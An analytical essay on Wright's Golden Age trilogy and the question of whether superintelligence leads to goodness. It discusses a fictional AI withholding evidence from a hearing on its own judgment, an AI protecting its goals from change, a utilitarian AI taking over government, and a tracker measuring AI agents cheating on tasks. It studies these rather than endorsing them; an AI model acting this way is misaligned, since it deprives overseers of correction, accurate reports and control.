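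The Sophotechs' answer to the question of conflict depends on everyone accepting the same priority. It explains why they live in peace with one another but gives them no way to deal with a mind that prefers conflict.

Xenophon's charge is the hardest to dismiss. The Oecumene did try to keep its only starship at home, and Monsen thought the Sophotechs themselves favoured a closed society. Old-Woman-of-the-Sea, who is no friend of the invaders, has a similar grievance. She and her daughter spent two aeons making Venus habitable, and were happy there until it became another Earth under a mind just like Earthmind. But Harrier and Aurelian both help Phaethon, which would be strange if the Sophotechs wanted to keep humanity confined. Phaethon's refusal of Xenophon is sensible, but it is a judgement about Xenophon's honesty and doesn't answer his charge against the Sophotechs.

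A scifi.com review, copied by Wright in *Philosophical SF armed with ray guns*, quotes a passage saying that the Sophotechs, in dealing with mankind, must either keep their integrity or stop caring whether they make people's troubles worse. Such indifference, it says, "is incompatible, by definition, with benevolence". The passage describes how a benevolent machine would behave, but a definition can't show that the Sophotechs are benevolent, which Xenophon denies.

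The scifi.com reviewer also mentions that the third chapter contains a "sly criticism" of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's robots have built-in orders to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. According to Tropedia's *The Golden Oecumene*, a fan wiki page, the Sophotechs instead accept a duty to society and to their human parents because they have reasoned their way to it.

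### Into the sun

*The Golden Transcendence* opens with Phaethon in possession of his ship but obliged to let its legal owner, a Neptunian, come aboard. The Neptunian turns out to be a shell for the mind of Xenophon. Phaethon takes Xenophon prisoner and listens to the history of the colony, which moves him so much that he opens his armour to Xenophon's probes as a gesture of trust. The gesture is sincere, whereas on the barge he had only pretended to trust an enemy. Xenophon then tries to seize the ship, and Phaethon wins the battle only because a hidden ally appears.

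Xenophon has been signalling to something inside the sun. Only the Phoenix Exultant might survive there, so Phaethon picks up Daphne and goes down to confront the Nothing. Meanwhile the solar system prepares for the Transcendence, the merging of all its minds every thousand years. According to the publisher's synopsis of *The Golden Transcendence* on BingeBooks, this universal mind will judge "all the races of humanity and transhumanity".

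Kirkus and the scifi.com reviewer both ended their plot summaries with questions to avoid giving away the outcome, the latter asking whether even the Nothing would take part in the Transcendence. Wright's blurb in *The Golden Transcendence 07* places the battle in the core of the sun, in the core of Phaethon's mind and memory, and in the Transcendence itself, when "all truths are laid bare", which suggests more than an ordinary debate. The creature on the barge could protect its master by knowing almost nothing about itself, but that ignorance would be harder to maintain in a communion where every mind is open.

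In *Commentary on The Golden Age*, the blogger ginkgo100 reports that "rational conclusions" triumph in the end, and identifies the trilogy's evil as nihilism, emptiness and self-deception. Self-deception makes it hard to win by argument alone, as Phaethon's case shows. He explained away a diagnosis of his false fear, and gave in only when Daphne argued with him in person and offered to test the mind-reader on herself first. The scifi.com reviewer felt pity for the Nothing and the citizens of the Silent Oecumene.

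### Too much debate?

Kirkus found the third volume "structurally unsatisfying", with extended philosophical arguments, little momentum and a lengthy coda after the main conflict, but admired its "effortless intelligence". Monsen thought the action "bogs down" in debate and second-guessing. Publishers Weekly suggested that the long, meandering discussions would be easier to take in a film, where body language and tone of voice could help, and warned that most readers would need to take notes.

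Others disagreed. Nick Gevers, in a Locus review that Wright quoted in *Locus Reviews my latest book! Yeah for me!*, called the ending "one of the grandest narrative climaxes in the SF canon". The scifi.com reviewer enjoyed Wright's jumps between philosophy and ray guns, and found "seldom a dull minute". Sauve (2005), in *The Golden Age Trilogy, John C. Wright*, loved the whole trilogy without reservation, but took five months to read it.

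The complaint about pace is probably fair, since even an admirer like Sauve found the trilogy exhausting, but cutting the debates would have been a poor remedy. The enemy claims that reason cannot settle anything between minds, and Wright could hardly answer that with a battle alone. The debates work best when the opponent is worth arguing with. Phaethon calls the creature on the barge the least persuasive negotiator he has ever met, and that scene gets its tension from the danger to Daphne and from his bluff. Xenophon is a better opponent, because even Kirkus found his arguments plausible.

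### The end of the golden age

The danger continues after the confrontation in the sun. In his last appendix, Wright describes a "warlike colonial age" in which the Golden Oecumene must defend itself against further attacks from the Silent Oecumene, "both physical and subtle". The liberty, wealth and tolerance of the old society are "sharply curtailed", and survival requires more uniformity in how people think and behave.

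Wright does not say who imposes this uniformity, but a society might want it as a defense. The enemy initially defeated Phaethon by changing his beliefs, and people who are free to believe anything are vulnerable to that kind of attack. The enemy had faced a similar problem when it sent an agent to Earth, and seems to have solved it by making the agent unable to listen. The Golden Oecumene's remedy is presumably much milder, but it also protects people by limiting what they can believe.

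Phaethon gets his colonies, as do his brothers Bellerophon and Icarus. For many generations the new worlds lack the capital to live as well as the mother world, and the unsuccessful ones struggle even to maintain the machinery of immortality. The Hortators had warned that colonies would bring war, and war does come, though Wright blames the Silent Oecumene for the attacks. The Transcendence may have foreseen how the war would end, but it gave no hint to the people who had to fight, and "even the Earthmind cannot see all outcomes". Wright is sure of only one gain, that no single disaster or war can wipe out mankind once civilization has spread among the nearer stars.

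## Does greater intelligence lead to goodness?

Before Daphne goes into exile, she asks Rhadamanthus, the Sophotech that runs Phaethon's family home, whether an evil Sophotech could be behind his troubles. Rhadamanthus doubts that one could exist. He tells her that humans can do evil because they can be illogical. They ignore their true motives and justify their crimes with bad reasons. To think this way, a Sophotech would have to be unaware of the core of its own mind, unable to examine itself, and unwilling to follow a thought to its conclusion. These defects would severely limit what it could do.

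His answer depends on an argument that Wright spreads over all three volumes. It has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Philosophers call this moral realism.
2. Reason can discover which claims these are.
3. A mind that can inspect and rewrite itself will remove its own errors, including moral ones.
4. A mind that knows what is good will act on it.

If all four are true, any machine with enough intelligence and self-knowledge will be good, whoever built it and for whatever purpose.

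### Moral truth and reason

Daphne teases Phaethon that it flatters his vanity to think only a superintelligence could have tricked him. He answers that "the truth is not determined by my opinions," nor by anybody else's, and that even cowards sometimes have the truth. In a passage from the first volume that readers chose for the page *The Golden Age Quotes*, Wright similarly writes that a truth is no truer because many people know it.

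Neither passage is specifically about morality, and a person can believe in objective facts about planets without believing in objective facts about right and wrong. Rhadamanthus connects the two when he tells Daphne that Sophotechs see morality as nothing more than "symmetrical and objective logic" applied to free will. By symmetry he presumably means that anyone who claims a right must grant it to others in the same position. Eveningstar, the Sophotech of the Red manor, gives the example that people may decide individualism is too dangerous, but must not tolerate the idea of suppressing free thought, because they used their own freedom of thought to reach that decision.

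Symmetry rules out hypocrisy but little else. The creature on the barge believed that an act is moral only if the person who does it gains nothing. That rule applies to everyone equally, and it led the creature to recommend eternal suffering. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare used "fanatic" for someone who would accept a terrible rule even if he became its victim. A fanatic can be perfectly consistent, so Rhadamanthus would need some further moral truth to show that he is wrong. Rhadamanthus doesn't tell Daphne what that truth is or how to find it through reasoning.

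### Minds that examine themselves

The trilogy's best support for the idea of self-correcting minds comes from the Silent Oecumene, whose people eventually built thinking machines despite their old law. In *The Golden Transcendence Quotes*, Wright describes a second generation of these machines, which their makers imprinted with orders much like Asimov's laws. Every machine discarded the orders within microseconds of waking.

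Phaethon thinks the makers should have expected this. A self-aware machine is aware of its own thinking, and an intelligent machine works out the causes of things, so a machine that is both will eventually work out what causes its thoughts. Once it can see an implanted command, it can choose whether to obey.

In the second volume, self-examination can create a person. Eveningstar gives Daphne a ring containing a library and a simple mind, and warns her not to ask it philosophical questions about itself, because answering them would make it self-aware. Phaethon began as an invented character, a destroyer of colonial worlds, and became a person when somebody asked him too many introspective questions. He later hesitates to report Ironjoy to the police because he fears that posterity will think him petty.

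A mind that can disregard bad orders can disregard good ones too. If a machine sees that its makers gave it a fondness for humans, it can drop that fondness as easily as it would drop an order. It needs some standard for deciding which drives to keep, and knowing where a drive came from doesn't provide one.

Phaethon's case also counts against Rhadamanthus's argument. He refuses to look into his horror of the Cacophiles, yet on the same night he repairs the circuits of a drowned house, restarts its generator and pumps out the water. He has a serious blind spot about his mind and is still an excellent engineer. Rhadamanthus may be right that a blind spot would cripple a Sophotech, but he gives no reason to think it must affect everything the machine does. Wright tests this point in the third volume, when Phaethon confronts the Nothing.

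### Knowing the good and doing it

Rhadamanthus compares the Sophotechs to a competent doctor who doesn't need to treat himself. In this comparison, humans talk so much about morality because they are still ill, while a healthy mind does what is right and gets on with its work.

Helion, a human being, acts this way in Wright's account of his death. As the solar storm grew, Helion's crew fled, because immortality had left them unable to imagine risking their lives. Helion realized that nobody is truly immortal, since even the stars will die, and concluded that "only the grace and virtue with which it is lived matters". So he stayed at his post and put up one magnetic shield after another until the fire reached him.

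Helion's insight leads straight to action, as the argument requires. But he was also trying to save his son, and he had discovered that he loved his son more than life. A man who understood the same truth about mortality, but had no son on the ship and no life's work to protect, might have gone with the crew.

### Other reasons for the Sophotechs to be good

Wright also gives several explanations of the Sophotechs' goodness that don't depend on intelligence alone. In the most surprising one, Eveningstar tells Daphne that human lives and values matter to the Sophotechs because people made them "along human templates". She admits that "historical accident" could have produced Sophotechs that did not care about human values at all, though she denies that the values are arbitrary. If she is right, a machine could be as intelligent as she is without caring about human lives.

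Rhadamanthus adds that in a universe without humans, the Sophotechs would not have created them, because they would have preferred "more perfect forms". But Rhadamanthus argues that parents who would never choose to have a crippled child cannot reverse the decision once the child is born, and that humanity is the Sophotechs' parent rather than their child. Perhaps any rational mind could follow this moral argument, but it gives the machines a special duty only to the people who made them.

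In the appendices to the *Golden Age Trilogy*, Wright offers two more explanations. One is that the Sophotechs chose mental architectures that would minimize their disagreements, and in effect programmed themselves to make any sacrifice needed to preserve the social order. Less intelligent machines followed their example. The other is that Earthmind's priorities are older. Some scholars trace them to the absolute moral standard of the middle fifth age. Wright calls these priorities "rather callous and laissez-faire". They are a better explanation for why Earthmind leaves people alone than for why it would love them.

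Wright told West that once people have the technology to alter minds, they can build a mind "to meet any desired standard of moral uprightness". Finney, who saw the first volume as a version of Friendly AI, read the Sophotechs in much the same way. A darker example of moral design in the novel is the practice the Hortators condemn as child-slavery, in which a child is programmed to volunteer freely to obey its parent in everything. The practice is legal, and it evidently works. Such a child could perhaps see the programming and reject it, as Phaethon says any self-aware mind can, but the programming ensures that it never wants to.

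The Sophotechs also have selfish reasons to behave well. They expect a Universal Mind to form one day from all the minds that freely agree to join it. It will live mostly after the last stars have gone out, on a dwindling store of energy, and some parts of it will have to sacrifice themselves for others. If its members were willing to attack innocents to survive, they would spend that time in an unimaginably long war. So it will exclude anyone who starts a fight, and the Sophotechs want to join.

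The Sophotechs also explain why they do not quietly pressure humanity out of existence and merge the survivors into a single mind. Half of that mind's memories would belong to murder victims and half to murderers, and it could not combine them without hating or deceiving itself. This would deter a machine that cares about the state of its own mind over billions of years, but not one with a goal it could finish in a few days.

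### Why the explanation matters

If goodness comes from intelligence, the builders of a superintelligence can leave its values alone and concentrate on making it reason clearly, and only damaged machines will be dangerous. But if the Sophotechs are good because of their human templates, their inheritance or their own early choices, another civilization with a different starting point could build machines that are equally intelligent but terrible. Its engineers would have to get the values right, probably before the machines became too powerful to correct.

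The explanations can be combined. A machine might get some concern for people from its makers, then use reason to extend and correct it. This is probably the most plausible account of the Sophotechs, but it still depends on the values they started with. Even the machines that chose peaceful architectures must already have preferred peace.

Daphne has little chance of finding out which explanation is true. Sophotechs control 90% of the society's resources and useful energy. Rhadamanthus, who is talking to her in the form of a penguin, tells her that his manner is an act he developed to seem unthreatening, and that his real motives are "somewhat abstract".

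Rhadamanthus's conduct at Phaethon's hearing is also troubling. Somebody had supposedly used Phaethon's money to buy the program that falsified his memories, but Phaethon had no money. Anything he bought came out of Helion's account, which Rhadamanthus managed, and Rhadamanthus had no memory of the payment. He did not tell the Hortators this because he thought it would not change their verdict and that silence would help to catch whoever was responsible. He had consulted two simulated versions of Phaethon, who agreed with him and also hoped to damage the Hortators' prestige. When the real Phaethon hears about this in exile, he thinks it was insane. Rhadamanthus may have been right about the verdict, but Phaethon, who lost everything as a result, had no say in the decision except through copies he did not know had been consulted.

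### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out the standard objection to arguments like Rhadamanthus's. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks simple goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

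Suppose the paperclip machine examines itself and learns that a careless programmer gave it its desire for paperclips. It is fully aware of its core, can examine it freely, and follows every thought to the end, so it has none of the defects that Rhadamanthus listed. When it considers removing the desire, it works out that a future self without it would make fewer paperclips. So it keeps the desire, and probably takes steps to protect it. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity, and expects it in machines whose goals differ widely.

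Phaethon is right that the machine *can* change its goal, but it sees no reason to, because it judges every change by the goal it already has. It would want to find an arithmetical mistake, though, because the mistake would lead to fewer paperclips.

The thesis could hold even if moral realism is true and the machine knows every moral truth. Philosophers disagree about whether someone could sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If this is possible, as it seems to be for some psychopaths, knowing what is good is not enough to make a machine good. If it is impossible, Bostrom answers that a machine might lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral truths fully, and still be brilliant at achieving its goals.

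### Could a superintelligence converge on moral truth?

Some people reply that intelligence includes good values by definition. The forum post *The Superwisdom Thesis* treats the ability to tell valuable things from worthless ones as part of intelligence, and suggests that a superintelligence would treasure humans for their elegance. A commenter objected that a machine could recognize elegance without thinking that it makes anything valuable. The commenter is right, and the definition would not help anyway, because people would still have to deal with a machine that had bad values and could outwit everyone on Earth, even if it didn't count as intelligent.

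The engineer J. Storrs Hall suggests in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that people have become better over history because they have become smarter, so machines that are smarter still, and free of our animal heritage, should be better than we are. But the people who improved already had human sympathies and had to live with one another. The same rise in intelligence might improve a mind much less if it lacked those sympathies and didn't have to live with others.

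The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer give a stronger reply in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which defends the moral theory of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought reason shows us that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone would believe that distant strangers count equally, since acting on this belief would not help a person have more descendants. They conclude that people probably hold the belief because reason lets them see that it is true. If so, a superintelligence should be able to see it too.

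In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick held that a rational being who recognizes a duty always has some impulse to do it. In humans this impulse competes with many others and often loses. A machine that had fewer competing impulses, or could edit them out, might simply do what it saw to be right. This is close to what Rhadamanthus meant when he compared himself to a healthy doctor.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in *The Singularity* (2010) that if a fully rational being is fully moral, as Kant held, machines that design ever smarter machines could produce a "morality explosion" along with the intelligence explosion. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view that reason cannot set our goals, but he was not certain.

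I find the argument that a superintelligence would *know* moral truths, if there are any, fairly convincing.

It is much harder to show that moral knowledge would motivate a machine. Sidgwick says rational beings have an impulse to act on such knowledge, but Bostrom can answer that a machine might plan superbly without being rational in that sense. Even a machine that felt the impulse would have to decide to remove its other goals, and those goals would give it reasons to keep them.

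Convergence might also produce machines that Wright would dislike. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that does the most good overall. A utilitarian Sophotech would probably feed the Afloats regardless of what the Hortators had decreed, and might take over the government if it could run things better. Two civilizations could agree that superintelligence leads to moral truth and still be very surprised by what that truth was.

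### Evidence from current models

Present AI systems show that ability alone does not guarantee good behaviour. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both models are capable, so the size of the gap suggests that how a company trains its model matters a great deal, though the models also differ in ability and the figures cannot separate the two effects. The figures also cannot settle Rhadamanthus's claim, which was about minds that understand themselves completely and can rewrite whatever they find. No current model comes close to that, so a high cheating rate does not show what a far greater mind would do, and even a low rate does not show that a model has discovered any moral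 truths.

### Wright's own views

Wright was an atheist when he wrote the trilogy, but he already believed in objective morality. In an interview, Locus' *John C. Wright* (2006), he recalled that it was obvious to him at the time that "ethics is built into the structure of the universe". He added that a child needs a moral education to train his passions to follow reason, so he did not think intelligence was enough for goodness, at least in humans.

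In November 2003 Wright had a heart attack, nearly died and converted to Christianity. He told West in an interview a few months later that a supernatural revelation had prompted the conversion, and that he was surprised to find he was still a perfectly logical thinker. His view of morality seems to have changed little. He argued in the interview that if moral ideas are objective, a man who fails to grasp a moral principle is blind to natural moral law, rather than just having different tastes. The Catholic blogger ginkgo100 had never read a godless story so compatible with Christianity, and thought Wright had been "a rational atheist ready to meet a rational God".

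By 2014 Wright was arguing against some of the trilogy's admirers. In *Interview with Liberty Voice*, he recalled conversations with transhumanists, who hope to use technology to transcend human limits and expected to see the trilogy's marvels within their own lifetimes. One of them held that people should not teach a superior artificial mind any human morality, not even the Golden Rule, and should let it develop its own by trial and error. Wright found this view astonishing, though he allowed that perhaps only one man had ever held it. He thought anyone who values genius above saintliness will easily be tempted to make an idol of an artificial intellect, "complete with human sacrifice".

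The transhumanist's proposal is close to what Rhadamanthus told Daphne. If a clear-thinking machine will find the moral law by itself, it should be safe to let it look. Wright could reply that moral truths are objective, like those of arithmetic, but that children still learn arithmetic faster and more reliably from a teacher. That is a reasonable position, but it makes a machine's goodness depend partly on who taught it.
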